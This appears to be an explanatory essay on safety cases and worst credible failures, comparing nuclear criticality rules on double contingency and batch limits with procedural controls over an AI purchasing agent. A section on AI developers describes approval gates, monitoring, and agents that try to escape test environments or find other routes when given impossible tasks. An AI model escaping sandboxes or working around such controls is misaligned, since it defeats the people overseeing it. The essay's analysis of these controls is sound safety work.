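# Worst credible failures in safety cases for AI systems governed by human procedures

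## What are safety cases, procedural controls and worst credible failures?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have recently taken up the idea. The writer of a safety case must decide which failures the system has to be able to survive. If safety depends mainly on people following a procedure, this includes judging how badly they might depart from it.

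Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision, to buy cloud-computing capacity. A written procedure allows the agent to spend £1,000 a day, and a member of staff must approve anything above that. The agent's account holds £200,000, and the bank will pay out any sum up to the balance. The procedure could fail if the member of staff approves a request without reading it, or if the agent places a large order before anyone has looked. The company's safety argument could allow for a loss of £1,000, which the procedure permits, £10,000, which one mistyped zero would cause, or £200,000, which is the most the account can lose. The company would need little more than an expenses policy if the argument assumed a £1,000 loss, but it may need a different account if the argument assumed £200,000.

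### What a safety case contains and where it came from

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The claim (the paper's "objective") states what "safe enough" means, which here is that the agent will not cause a loss the company cannot bear. The evidence might be approval logs and the results of test orders. The argument explains why that evidence is relevant and sufficient. The operating context, or scope, states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as this version of the agent, this account and these staff. If the company moves the agent to an account with a larger balance, the old case no longer covers it.

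Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. The case has to explain why good practices make the outcome acceptable, not just list them. Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which say a case should have a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. The principles warn that producing a safety case does not make a plant safe, because staff still have to apply the limits it sets. They also warn against using a case to justify decisions that managers have already made.

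Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Safety cases then spread largely because of accidents. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell (1992), then head of the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, traced the onshore rules to two accidents: an explosion at a Flixborough chemical plant in 1974, which killed 28 workers, and the release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy two years later. Those rules only required operators to give the regulator certain information. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should submit a safety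 case for each installation. Offshore operators now had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate and get the regulator to accept the demonstration.

The change was partly a reaction against design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, assurance in these industries had meant showing that a product met the rules, but after the accidents of the 1960s to 1980s critics objected that this did not push developers to examine the safety of the whole system. Critics of safety cases say that a weak case can give false assurance and that reviewers struggle to spot one. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

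In the older industries, engineers develop a safety case from the start of design and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that much of the work on safety cases for AI instead produces a justification for release once development is over.

### Why procedures come last

Safety engineers treat some kinds of control as better than others. One example comes from nuclear criticality safety, the discipline of preventing an accidental chain reaction in material such as enriched uranium or plutonium. ONR's *Criticality Safety* (2024), a guide for inspectors, ranks controls by what has to happen for them to work. A passive engineered control needs no action, an active engineered control needs a safety system to act, and an administrative, or procedural, control needs a person to act. The same ranking can be applied by analogy to the purchasing agent.

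| Control | Plant handling fissile material | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Passive engineered | A vessel too narrow to sustain a chain reaction | An account that never holds more than £1,000 |
| Active engineered | A valve that closes when a detector reads too high | Payment software that refuses any order above the daily limit |
| Procedural | A worker who weighs each batch against a written limit | A member of staff who approves orders above £1,000 |

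The narrow vessel prevents a sustained chain reaction because too many neutrons escape through its walls. Its designers must show that this holds for any reasonably foreseeable quantity and concentration of material. If it does, a tired worker who pours in too much will not cause an accident. The weighing rule does not protect against this mistake, so ONR expects "a robust justification" where procedural controls alone prevent criticality.

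ONR's general principles use a finer scale. They rank active systems that start automatically above those that someone must switch on, and they rank measures that only reduce the consequences, such as filters, below procedures. Lower-ranked controls are still useful alongside one near the top. The company could cap the account and still ask staff to approve large orders, in case the cap has an error.

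Procedures rank low because, as ONR puts it, people, processes and organisations "can have more failure modes than plant components". A vessel can corrode or be made to the wrong dimensions, but a weighing rule can fail because the scale has drifted, a label is wrong, the worker is in a hurry or a supervisor has waived the rule for the day. ONR accepts an operator's action as part of the protection against a fault only if the operator has enough time and information to diagnose the fault and has had suitable training. At existing plants, it also requires written procedures and assurance that staff comply with them. Few approval screens would meet these conditions without some changes. A person who sees only a supplier's name and an "approve" button, for example, lacks the information to notice that an order is ten times too large.

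### Procedural controls at AI developers

AI developers rely on many controls of this kind. The most familiar is approval before an agent gets wider access. OpenAI (2026) describes such a policy for its internal use of the coding agent Codex. The agent must ask before it acts outside its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it normally works, or accesses an unfamiliar internet domain. The user can approve one action or all actions of that type for the rest of the session. The second option covers requests that the user has not yet seen.

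Configuration checks are another procedural control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against cyber misuse. Testers should verify the test environment's configuration before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for other ways to complete it.

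Human review takes place at several points. At OpenAI, an automated system examines unusual behaviour by Codex and passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the behaviour is expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate. At Anthropic, people adjudicate warnings about flawed training environments. Anthropic reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed these warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. When Anthropic's monitoring software detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The block is an engineered control, but anything that depends on the human reading the alert and acting on it is procedural.

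Unlike procedural controls such as approval rules, enforced permissions and network isolation would still work if everyone ignored their instructions for a day. According to OpenAI's documentation for Codex, the operating system enforces the sandbox, including for other programs that the agent starts. Within OpenAI, administrators set requirements that users cannot override. Anthropic blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

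Some controls are neither purely procedural nor purely engineered. Anthropic asks testers to write the boundaries of an exercise into the agent's prompt as instructions, for example "You should not access the internet". No employee carries out that instruction, but it has the weakness of a procedure because it works only while the agent complies. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a second AI agent that can approve low-risk requests in place of the user, involves no human decision on each request, but its protection depends on a model's judgement rather than a fixed boundary. Even a sandbox, which is an engineered control, depends on people to configure it, so the claim "The agent has no internet access" can depend on somebody having followed a checklist correctly.

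### Limits, upsets and credible failures

The £1,000 in the company's procedure is a nominal limit, the value that the procedure tells people to stay within. ONR's nearest term is "operating rule", which covers any limit or condition that the safety case identifies as necessary for safety. The agent's reach is everything it could affect with the access, credentials, money and time it has, whatever its instructions. In this example, that includes the full £200,000.

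An upset is a departure from the conditions that the safety case treats as normal. ONR uses "fault" in much the same sense and counts human error as a cause, so an approval given without reading is an upset, as is a crash in the payment software. Several upsets can also have a common cause, a single event or flaw that defeats several safeguards together. For example, if the approval screen displays pounds as pence, a second approver using the same screen adds very little protection.

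Analysts cannot examine every possible upset separately, so they look for a bounding case, one that is at least as severe as every case it is meant to cover, in every respect that matters. Intuition can pick the wrong one. Solid fissile material generally needs less mass to go critical when it is denser, but ONR's criticality guide points out that a lower density can be the worse case for a group of separate containers, because neutrons then pass between them more readily. Likewise, for the purchasing agent, a loss of £200,000 bounds every theft or error that draws on the account, but not the harm if the agent publishes the suppliers' passwords.

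A credible upset is one that the safety case's writers accept could happen. The worst credible failure is the most severe of these, and the case must show that its consequences would be tolerable. "Credible" is narrower than "conceivable". For example, a fire that destroys the bank's records during a disputed payment is conceivable, but the company may decide to leave it out of the case. ONR's criticality guide often uses "reasonably foreseeable" for a similar purpose. It also calls for double contingency, the rule that an accident must require at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in conditions.

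The design basis is the set of faults a system's protection must be shown to withstand. For a nuclear facility, ONR lets analysts leave out internal faults expected to start less than about once in 100,000 years, and natural hazards expected less than once in 10,000 years. For each remaining fault, they assume the facility starts in the most demanding state the operating rules allow, then work through the further failures that could follow. Faults outside the design basis can still happen, so the operator must show by other means that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Where the hazard is high, it must also analyse severe accidents beyond what the design allowed for.

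Severity and probability are separate quantities. Suppose the mistyped zero costs £10,000 and happens once a year, while the loss of the whole balance costs £200,000 and happens once in a thousand years. Averaged over time, the typing error costs £10,000 a year and the larger loss costs £200. An analyst who ranks failures by average cost would start with the typing error. An analyst looking for the worst credible failure would use probability only to decide whether the larger loss is credible enough to list, and if it is, would rank it first because it is more severe. A safety target can combine severity and probability. An illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues treats a yearly probability of one in ten million or more as unacceptable for an AI system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Such a target requires an estimate of the probability. If nobody can estimate it with much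 confidence, or if the potential for harm is especially great, ONR may give most of its attention to that potential, which it calls the hazard, and less to the risk.

A best estimate is the most accurate figure available, with no deliberate bias. A conservative estimate is deliberately pessimistic, by an amount that should reflect the uncertainty and the importance of the figure. If the company's logs show that staff miss one bad order in twenty, the best estimate is one in twenty. A conservative analyst might assume one in five because the logs cover only quiet months. ONR uses best estimates for how often most faults begin and conservative analysis for what happens next. Where the evidence is too thin for a credible best estimate, it asks for conservative or bounding values. It also cautions against undue pessimism, which can mislead the people who use the case to make decisions.

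A cautious figure is also insufficient if the harm rises steeply just beyond it. ONR asks analysts to check for such a "cliff edge", where a small change in an assumption leads to a disproportionate increase in harm. The purchasing account would have one if the bank automatically extended £5 million of credit when the balance reached zero.

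## Should a safety case assume that the limit is kept or broken?

The company with the purchasing agent could write its safety case in two ways. It could analyse the system at its nominal limit, showing that it can bear the £1,000 loss that its procedure permits and arguing separately, from approval logs and staff training, that larger orders almost never get through. That case depends on how often people breach the limit. Alternatively, the company could analyse the system at the worst credible breach. It would decide how large an order its staff might credibly let through, perhaps £10,000, and show that it can bear that loss, so the case would depend on how far over the limit people could go.

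Nuclear criticality safety is a good field for comparing the two approaches. Its specialists set written limits on quantities that workers measure out by hand, and they can calculate what happens when a worker exceeds a limit.

### Why a small excess can be dangerous

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases several neutrons. Some escape from the material, some are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, and others split more nuclei. The material is critical when, on average, one neutron from each split causes another split, so the reaction sustains itself. The effective multiplication factor is the rate at which fission produces neutrons divided by the rate at which the material loses them. A chain reaction dies away if the factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A growing reaction can give off enough radiation to kill people nearby.

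A system can become dangerous suddenly when a limit is broken. *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Callihan, Ozeroff and colleagues, 1956), a handbook for American plants, gives the example of a cylinder ten inches wide, surrounded by a neutron reflector. With 2.2 kg of uranium-235 in solution, its multiplication factor is 0.9. Another 900 g makes it critical, and only 67 g more puts the reaction out of control. An analyst who assumed that a nominal limit of 2.2 kg was kept would find the cylinder subcritical, but if a worker loaded that amount twice by mistake, the second load would be more than twice the 967 g needed to lose control.

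A published limit may not include a margin for workers exceeding it. *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Thomas, 1978), a later revision of the same handbook, quotes the American criticality standard's definition of a "subcritical limit", which allows for uncertainty in the calculations and experiments behind it but not for a double batch or a faulty measurement. Earlier editions made deliberately cautious recommendations, but the 1978 edition left it to each plant's specialist to add a margin for credible upsets. A plant that copied a figure from the 1978 edition onto a sign above the workbench would be assuming, perhaps without realising, that its workers never exceed the limit.

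Staff at the US Department of Energy (DOE) review the safety analyses of its contractors who handle fissile material. DOE's *Review Guide for Criticality Safety Evaluations* (1999) quotes the American standard on the causes of industrial criticality accidents. The accidents happened because people had failed to anticipate the conditions that arose. None came from a miscalculated multiplication factor, so a correct calculation at the nominal limit would not have helped.

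### What double contingency demands

Double contingency draws on both approaches. Each upset must be unlikely, which is a claim about how often people and equipment fail, but the material must also stay subcritical after any single upset. *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle*, guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists three requirements in American regulations: operators must make high-consequence accidents "highly unlikely", keep processes subcritical in normal and abnormal conditions, and apply double contingency to new facilities.

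The American standard, which DOE (2007) quotes in its rules for writing criticality evaluations, applies double contingency to changes in "process conditions". These are the physical properties that affect the reaction, such as the mass of fissile material, the amount of water and the spacing between containers. The changes must be unlikely, independent and concurrent, and each of these requirements rules out some arguments that an analyst might make.

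ONR's rough test is that a contingency is generally not "unlikely" if an analyst could foresee it happening more than once in a plant's lifetime, which ONR takes as 50 years. Errors in a task that workers repeat thousands of times a year can easily fail this test. For example, if workers weigh 5,000 batches a year and load a double batch once in every 1,000, they will do so five times a year, or 250 times in 50 years. A second person who independently checks each load and misses one error in 1,000 would reduce the expected number to 0.25. ONR therefore notes that frequent operations, such as moving fissile material, may need several safety measures before a breach counts as unlikely.

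DOE reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It generally does not accept the failure of one procedural control as a contingency, and it gives extra scrutiny to controls that depend on a sign-off, a second check or a count of containers. It does generally accept a flood, an earthquake or a fire that sets off the sprinklers. Two procedural controls would probably count together if both had to fail before criticality became possible. DOE's example is a sign-off that the valves are in the right position, followed later by a second check by a different person who is at least as qualified. If the analyst cannot show that an upset is unlikely, it is treated as part of normal operation, and the process must tolerate further upsets as well.

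ONR considers two contingencies independent only if neither can cause the other and no common event can cause both. For example, a flood can fill a vessel with water, which slows the neutrons and makes them better at splitting nuclei. It can also surround the vessel with water, which reflects escaping neutrons back. These are not independent contingencies, because the same flood can cause both. DOE raises the same concern about safeguards that rely on the same laboratory sample result, since they will both fail if the result is wrong.

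DOE's guidance on independence has become stricter. The 1999 guide lets an analyst rely on several controls over one property, such as mass, if the controls are independent and each is unlikely to fail. Under DOE (2007), a process does not meet the double contingency rule if an accident is credible and the plant controls only one property. A plant therefore could not meet the rule by adding more people to check the same weight.

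Two upsets are concurrent if the first lasts until the second begins, even if they start years apart. This matters when nobody notices the first. Suppose a worker overfills a container in a building that floods once a century on average. If another worker finds the mistake within a day, the chance of a flood before then is about 1 in 36,500. If nobody finds it for 20 years, the chance is about 18%. ONR uses a double-batched container in long-term storage as an example of an upset that needs particular care for this reason.

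Thomas explains that the American standard recommends double contingency but does not require it. Reviewers find it hard to confirm that a plant has applied the rule properly, and one contingency may be enough where heavy shielding protects the workers. DOE also warns analysts not to assume that a process has no credible accident just because it satisfies the rule.

### Why "double batching" and not "overbatch"

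DOE tells reviewers to ask "How bad can the situation credibly get?" and then whether the system would stay subcritical if it got that bad. Listing "overbatch" as an upset doesn't answer the first question, because an overbatch is any quantity above the limit for one batch. DOE wants the entry to read "double batching", which means twice the limit, provided that the analyst has determined that two batches is the most a worker could credibly load.

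"Overbatch" covers an excess of one gram as well as one kilogram, so an analyst who calls an overbatch unlikely has to show that any excess is unlikely. By ONR's yardstick, this claim fails if anyone can foresee two slightly heavy batches in 50 years. Scales drift and people misread them, so few plants could defend the claim. The word also gives the analyst no mass to use in the calculation, and no vessel that relies on a mass limit could pass if the overbatch had no upper bound.

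An analyst who writes "double batching" accepts that small excesses will happen. The analyst then claims that controls make a double batch unlikely, that the vessel stays subcritical if one occurs, and that nobody could credibly load more. A reviewer can check each claim against the plant's records, its procedures or a separate calculation.

The analyst should also state how much margin is left. In DOE's sample statement, computer calculations show that a double-batched system stays subcritical, and that it takes four batches with full water reflection to make it critical. The system would therefore stay subcritical even with a third batch, which its analyst had judged nobody would load. DOE now lists the 1999 guide as archived, but the distinction between the two terms does not depend on the guide's status.

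### How much a double-batch limit protects

The minimum critical mass is the smallest quantity that can sustain a chain reaction under the most favourable conditions. In its 1999 guide, DOE gives the rule of thumb that the quantity after a contingency should not exceed 90% of the critical value. If the contingency is a double batch, the limit L for one batch and the minimum critical mass M must satisfy 2L ≤ 0.9M, so L can be at most 0.45M.

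The European Nuclear Society (ENS) glossary entry *Critical mass* gives a minimum critical mass of 784 g for uranium-235 and 494 g for plutonium-239, both for a sphere of solution surrounded by water. DOE's *Guide of Good Practices for Occupational Radiation Protection in Uranium Facilities* (2004) gives about 800 g for uranium-235. The table uses the ENS figures, rounded to the nearest gram.

| Batches loaded | Share of minimum critical mass | Uranium-235 | Plutonium-239 | Could it go critical? |
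|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45% | 353 g | 222 g | No |
| Two | 90% | 706 g | 445 g | No |
| Three | 135% | 1,058 g | 667 g | Yes |

This limit protects against one complete extra batch, which a worker might load after forgetting that a colleague on the previous shift had already filled the vessel. The protection holds for any shape of vessel and any amount of ordinary water, because the minimum critical mass is calculated for the worst case of both. It might not hold beside a better reflector than water, such as beryllium, but Thomas notes that such reflectors are uncommon in processing plants.

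The limit does not protect against a third batch, and workers have gone past a double batch in real accidents, including one at Tokai-mura in Japan in 1999. Smaller errors can also use up the margin. Two batches of uranium at the limit are only 78 g below the minimum critical mass. If the scale reads low and each batch is 12% over the limit, one batch is still harmless, but two come to 101% of the minimum critical mass. Since small excesses are part of normal operation, the analyst should allow for them before doubling. For an error of 5%, the condition becomes 2 × 1.05 × L ≤ 0.9M, which reduces the uranium limit from 353 g to 336 g.

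A wrong label can make the limit ineffective even if the material is weighed correctly. If a worker mistakes plutonium for uranium and loads 353 g, the vessel contains 71% of plutonium's minimum critical mass. A second batch brings it to 143%. ONR also tells inspectors to consider deposits hidden in ducts and drains, which could keep growing even if every batch was within the limit. A limit on each container does not by itself address the hazard of neutrons passing between neighbouring containers.

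A plant that analysed only the nominal limit could set it at 90% of the minimum critical mass, or 706 g, and process the same amount of uranium in half as many batches. But the first double batch would put 180% of the minimum critical mass in the vessel, so the plant's safety would depend entirely on nobody making that mistake.

### The case against assuming the worst

Halving the batch size doubles the number of times workers must weigh and move material, which gives them twice as many chances to make a mistake. ONR expects operators to keep such movements to the minimum the process needs. In 1956, Callihan and colleagues already thought that a plant safe under full limitations would probably be "very inefficient and uneconomic". They described the practical approach as a combination of partial limits, each of which adds some safety.

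The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) sets out the objections in more detail. The forum represents British nuclear operators, who pay for excessive caution, but its examples come from real plants. Its main technical point is that pessimistic assumptions compound. To estimate a worker's dose after a release, an analyst might multiply the amount of radioactive material by the fraction that escapes and the fraction that the filters let through. If each figure is ten times worse than the best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate. The analyst may not notice the exaggeration, because each figure may look reasonable on its own.

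In one of the forum's examples, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp. The operator installed an interlock to keep the door shut when radiation was high. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The interlock was working, but the fuel gave off too little radiation to trigger it or to concern the operators. The forum worries that episodes like this discredit the whole safety case process.

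Unnecessary equipment can also create hazards. Designers gave one tank of hot radioactive liquid four cooling coils because they planned for the highest possible heat. The liquid became too cold, so operators took two coils out of service and wrote an instruction for restarting them. Nobody had considered that an idle coil might leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which would flow outside the shielding when someone turned the coil back on. A later safety review caught the problem before it caused any harm.

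A cautious assumption about one risk can increase another. Extra safety equipment needs inspection and testing, which exposes maintenance workers to radiation each time. A complicated safety case can delay the dismantling of an old plant, which leaves the original hazard in place for longer. ONR gives a similar example from waste storage, where very low limits on fissile material in each package mean more packages and a larger total dose to the workers who handle them. ONR wants operators to consider the total risk, since a small reduction in the criticality risk is of no use if another risk rises by more.

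Staff can take rules less seriously when the rules are too detailed. DOE describes an "infraction trap" involving a tank whose liquid sits in a narrow ring-shaped gap. The analyst specifies a thickness of 1.5 inches, plus or minus 0.125. If an inspector measures 1.3 or 1.7 inches, the plant has broken a criticality rule, although the tank would stay subcritical up to just over 3 inches. Such rules overwhelm staff with trivial demands and can hide more serious breaches. Thomas adds that hard-to-follow controls invite violations. A very cautious limit could therefore make a breach more likely.

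An alternative is to assign a probability to each pessimistic assumption instead of treating them all as certain. A criticality analyst might otherwise assume the largest possible mass, the amount of water that best sustains a chain reaction, and a full reflector, all together. If each had a 1-in-100 chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a million, and the plant might use this to justify a larger batch. However, one flood could supply both the water in the vessel and the water around it, which would raise the chance to 1 in 10,000. The plant would also need controls to keep conditions better than the worst case, and those controls could fail. ONR is willing to consider arguments that only a limited amount of water will be present, but it expects the operator to show that the water is adequately controlled and that there is a margin for excess.

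### When the pessimistic assumption is worth its cost

In many of the forum's examples, analysts lacked information they could have obtained. Someone could have measured the radiation on the ramp before the operator bought the interlock. In another example, analysts assumed that packages in a store would overheat if the ventilation failed, so they proposed an extra fan with its own electricity supply and strict operating instructions. The specialists had not modelled heat loss by conduction, and once they did, they found no release could reasonably occur. These examples are reasons to investigate the worst credible failure more carefully, but they do not show that an operator can safely assume workers will keep to the limit.

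The forum does not recommend that either. It wants the analysis of design-basis faults to be conservative overall, and suggests calculating consequences with pessimistic values for about two of the inputs and average values for the rest. It also gives examples of too little caution. In one, the author knew of two fires at a facility in ten years, argued that new precautions would prevent any more, and assumed a rate of one fire in 10,000 years. An estimate based on the facility's record would have been one every five years, which is 2,000 times as often. Managers defending a procedural limit could make the same mistake after each breach by pointing to retraining or a new checklist.

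The double-batch rule is also less extreme than a calculation that makes every input ten times worse, because it assumes one mistake of a stated size. The objection about multiplying assumptions is still partly right, because the 45% limit combines that mistake with the worst shape, the worst amount of water and a full reflector. Much of this is close to normal for a process that already uses solutions surrounded by water, but the limit may be much lower than necessary for a dry process. The plant could then use larger batches if it can defend its controls on water.

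How much caution is worthwhile depends on how the harm builds up. At one store, planners thought the dose rate from the worst radioactive package meant they needed a robot to move the packages. The forum points out that the average worker's dose depends on the average package, and the operator showed that people could move the packages safely. Harm from these doses adds up gradually, so typical values are a reasonable guide. Criticality is different because one overfilled vessel can kill someone, even if workers filled the previous thousand correctly. If the consequences become much worse just beyond the nominal limit, an argument that breaches are rare needs to be very strong, and an analyst who can make the system survive a breach should usually do so.

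### Why the choice matters more for procedures

With good engineered controls, the two approaches often give similar answers. The physical properties of DOE's ring-shaped tank, for example, limit how far it can depart from its design. Its walls would have to move a long way before the gap grew from 1.5 inches to 3, and analysts can estimate how far the walls could bulge from the tank's design pressure and any sources of pressure connected to it.

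A written batch limit has no such physical backing. A worker can load a second or third batch in the same way as the first. The most they could load depends on how much material is within reach and how much the vessel can hold, and neither has to be close to the written limit. ONR also points out that most criticality incidents have been due to human error, so an analyst cannot assume that a breach of procedure is unlikely.

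A second sign-off may add little if both people rely on the same faulty scale, and each may check less carefully because they trust the other to find mistakes. ONR demands a robust justification where procedural controls alone prevent criticality, and these weaknesses make that demand hard to meet with a record of good compliance. The record may show how often workers have broken the rule, but the operator also needs a reason to believe that the next breach will stay within what the plant can withstand.

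The company with the purchasing agent has the same difficulty if staff approval is its only control. If somebody approved an order above the £1,000 limit by mistake, only the £200,000 balance would cap its size. If the company names £10,000 as its worst credible loss, it has to explain why an order for £20,000 would not go through.

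## How is a worst credible failure chosen, and who can say what is incredible?

The company with the purchasing agent needs a method for choosing its worst credible loss that another analyst could follow to the same answer. Nuclear regulators have published detailed methods of this kind. For example, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a handbook, NUREG-1520, to review applications to run nuclear fuel plants. Its 2015 revision sets out what an applicant must analyse and when it may leave an accident out (NRC, 2015).

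### From a list of hazards to a bounding case

Analysts begin by listing everything that could cause serious harm. NRC wants the list to include hazards that later turn out to be minor, because otherwise a reviewer cannot tell whether the analysts considered them. The list should give the largest quantity of each dangerous material that the plant is intended to hold, and how the materials could interact. The analysis should also cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance. ONR adds decommissioning and interference from other work on the same site.

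A common way to build the list is a structured deviation study, in which a team applies a fixed set of prompts, such as "more", "too late" and "other than", to each step of a process. For the purchasing agent, "more" suggests an oversized order, "too late" suggests an approval that arrives after the agent has paid, and "other than" suggests a payment to the wrong supplier. Analysts also walk around the site, since people may not work as the diagrams show. The company could watch its staff use the approval screen on a busy afternoon. The team can also find failures it did not think of in records of past incidents and broken procedures.

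Analysts then group the entries to keep the work manageable. NRC lets one entry cover several accidents if they start with the same effect on the system, involve failures of the same controls, break the same safety limit and cause the same type and severity of harm. ONR tells analysts to add up the frequencies of all the faults in a group and use the most severe one to represent the group.

Listing a fault's causes separately can make the fault look too rare to consider. Suppose a fault occurs once in 20,000 years on average, which is often enough for ONR to include it in the design basis. If an analyst lists its ten equally likely causes separately, each occurs once in 200,000 years, which is below ONR's threshold of once in 100,000 years. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, calls this "salami slicing". The company would be doing the same if it treated hurried approvals,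 mistaken approvals and approvals by temporary staff as three separate rare events.

For each group, the analyst works out the most severe state it could reach. ONR starts from an "unprotected plant", ignoring every safety system. The analyst may count heavy shielding only if it is guaranteed to be present, the fault cannot damage it and it protects people without having to operate. NRC asks for the largest possible release and the worst weather. If that weather is rare, the analyst can include its rarity when estimating likelihood, but must not use average weather to reduce the estimated severity. By analogy, the company would ignore its approval rule and assume that the order arrives on the day the account is fullest.

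The analyst then screens out failures that are not credible and looks for a bounding case among the rest. For example, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Geological Disposal Generic Operational Safety Assessment Volume 4* (2016), which covers a planned underground store for British radioactive waste, identifies the sequence of events with the greatest criticality risk. A waste producer packs a container that breaks the store's acceptance rules, and it reaches the store without anyone noticing. Workers then place it with other faulty containers, water or another material that slows neutrons gets in, or both happen.

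According to the NDA assessment, a criticality would need two unlikely, independent changes. But several steps in this sequence are procedural failures that could have a common cause. If a producer misreads the acceptance rules, it may fill many containers wrongly, and an inspector with the same misunderstanding will pass them all. According to the assessment, generous margins in the mass limits should keep faulty containers safe. It includes no numerical calculations, because the design was still illustrative, and the procedures were not yet written. The independence of the failures therefore had yet to be demonstrated.

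### Grounds for ruling a failure out

American rules do not require a nuclear fuel plant to have safety controls against an accident that is not credible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts three grounds for calling an accident not credible, and an applicant needs to show only one.

One test of whether an event is credible is its frequency. An event from outside the process, such as an earthquake or an aircraft crash, is not credible if a conservative estimate puts its frequency at less than once in a million years.

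An upset can also be ruled incredible if the applicant has a convincing argument from physical laws that it cannot happen or is extremely unlikely. For example, natural uranium mixed with ordinary water cannot sustain a chain reaction in any quantity. A plant that handles nothing else could use this fact. If the plant also stored enriched uranium, the argument would depend on workers keeping the two apart, so it would no longer qualify.

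On the remaining ground, NRC allows an applicant to exclude an accident that would take "many unlikely events or errors for which there is no reason or motive". The applicant must consider a wide range of motives "short of intent to cause harm", so this test does not address sabotage. For example, a worker might skip a check to save time, or load a second batch because the shift is behind schedule. NRC also treats complete ignorance of safe procedures as credible for untrained staff. An applicant might be able to exclude a sequence that required a worker to carry containers through several locked doors, against instructions, to a vessel that the process never uses. The analyst has to know the job well enough to judge what could tempt people to do this, which is one reason the test transfers poorly to AI agents.

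Under NRC's motive test, an accident that has happened at any fuel plant can never count as incredible. It would be strange to ignore the same evidence when applying either of the other tests.

The company's £20,000 order fails all three tests. It comes from inside the process, no physical law prevents it, and it requires only one click by an employee with an obvious reason to hurry.

NRC warns applicants about circular reasoning. For example, an analyst might call an overflow incredible because an automatic valve would stop it. The plant would then need no safety controls against the overflow, so nobody would have to maintain the valve. Without maintenance, the valve may fail, which makes the overflow credible again. NRC therefore does not let an applicant call an event incredible because of a plant feature that could credibly fail or stop working after a change. The applicant has to list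 such a feature as a safety control and maintain it.

ONR gives inspectors a similar example, in which a monitor checks a room for radiation before a worker enters. ONR wants the analyst to count every attempted entry, and then treat the monitor as a safety system that might fail. Counting only the entries that the monitor fails to prevent would make dangerous entries look rare. Likewise, the company should count every oversized order the agent submits, including those its staff reject. Otherwise it could take credit for the approval rule twice, once when estimating how often oversized orders occur and again when estimating how often they are stopped.

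These restrictions leave little that an operator can call incredible. The NRC says only external events known to be extremely unlikely will typically qualify. For upsets within the process, the applicant usually has to show that a serious accident is "highly unlikely" and name the controls that make it so. Two simple procedural controls are not normally enough unless they have extra features such as large margins or better independence.

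ONR's frequency cut-offs have a narrower purpose, which is to decide what belongs in the design basis.

| Regulator | Type of event | Cut-off frequency | Effect of falling below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | External event | Once in 1 million years | The event is not credible and needs no safety controls |
| ONR | Fault within the facility | About once in 100,000 years | The event can be left out of the design basis |
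| ONR | Natural hazard | Once in 10,000 years | The event can be left out of the design basis |
| ONR | Full sequence of failures at a high-hazard facility | Typically once in 10 million years | The sequence can be left out of the design basis |

An earthquake expected once in 50,000 years would be credible under the NRC test but outside ONR's design basis. A British operator would still have to keep the risk from it as low as reasonably practicable. ONR also lets operators leave out of the design basis faults with small enough consequences, and structural failures where they have made a specific case for prevention.

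Cut-offs apply to one event at a time, so the combined frequency of the events screened out can be much higher than the cut-off. NRC notes that an analysis may identify hundreds of possible accidents. If an applicant screened out 300 separate events, each with a frequency just below once in a million years, one of them could occur about every 3,300 years. NRC's suggested limit for a single "highly unlikely" accident is once in 100,000 years. It derived that limit from a goal of less than one criticality accident per century in the whole industry, which implies roughly 1,000 possible accidents. A safety case that screens out many failures should therefore estimate their combined frequency.

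### Who makes the judgement

American regulations require the applicant to define "credible", and the NRC decides whether to accept the definition. The first definition therefore comes from an organisation that would save money by leaving accidents out of it.

NRC tries to reduce this conflict of interest through its requirements for the analysis team. The leader must understand the process but should not be the engineer responsible for it. At least one other member needs detailed experience of that type of process, because an outsider could miss hazards that its operators know about. NRC's reviewers then visit the plant and examine a small sample of the accidents that the applicant ruled not credible or considered minor. They look most closely at severe accidents that only procedural controls prevent.

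Much of this review depends on expert judgement. DOE (1999) says reviewers should be convinced, in their professional judgement, that "incredible events" are incredible, and should not worry about numerical probabilities of human error. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on the risks of AI, gives a reason to accept such judgements. It argues that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative assessments, and that they have no alternative when a choice is unavoidable.

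Judgement may be unavoidable, but the company can make it easier to challenge. A reviewer who samples the company's list of excluded failures might catch a bad exclusion, but will find it harder to notice a failure that nobody listed. The company could ask a second team to make its own list of failures before seeing the first team's. If the teams have different backgrounds, they are less likely to overlook the same things.

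### The maximum credible accident and Farmer's objection

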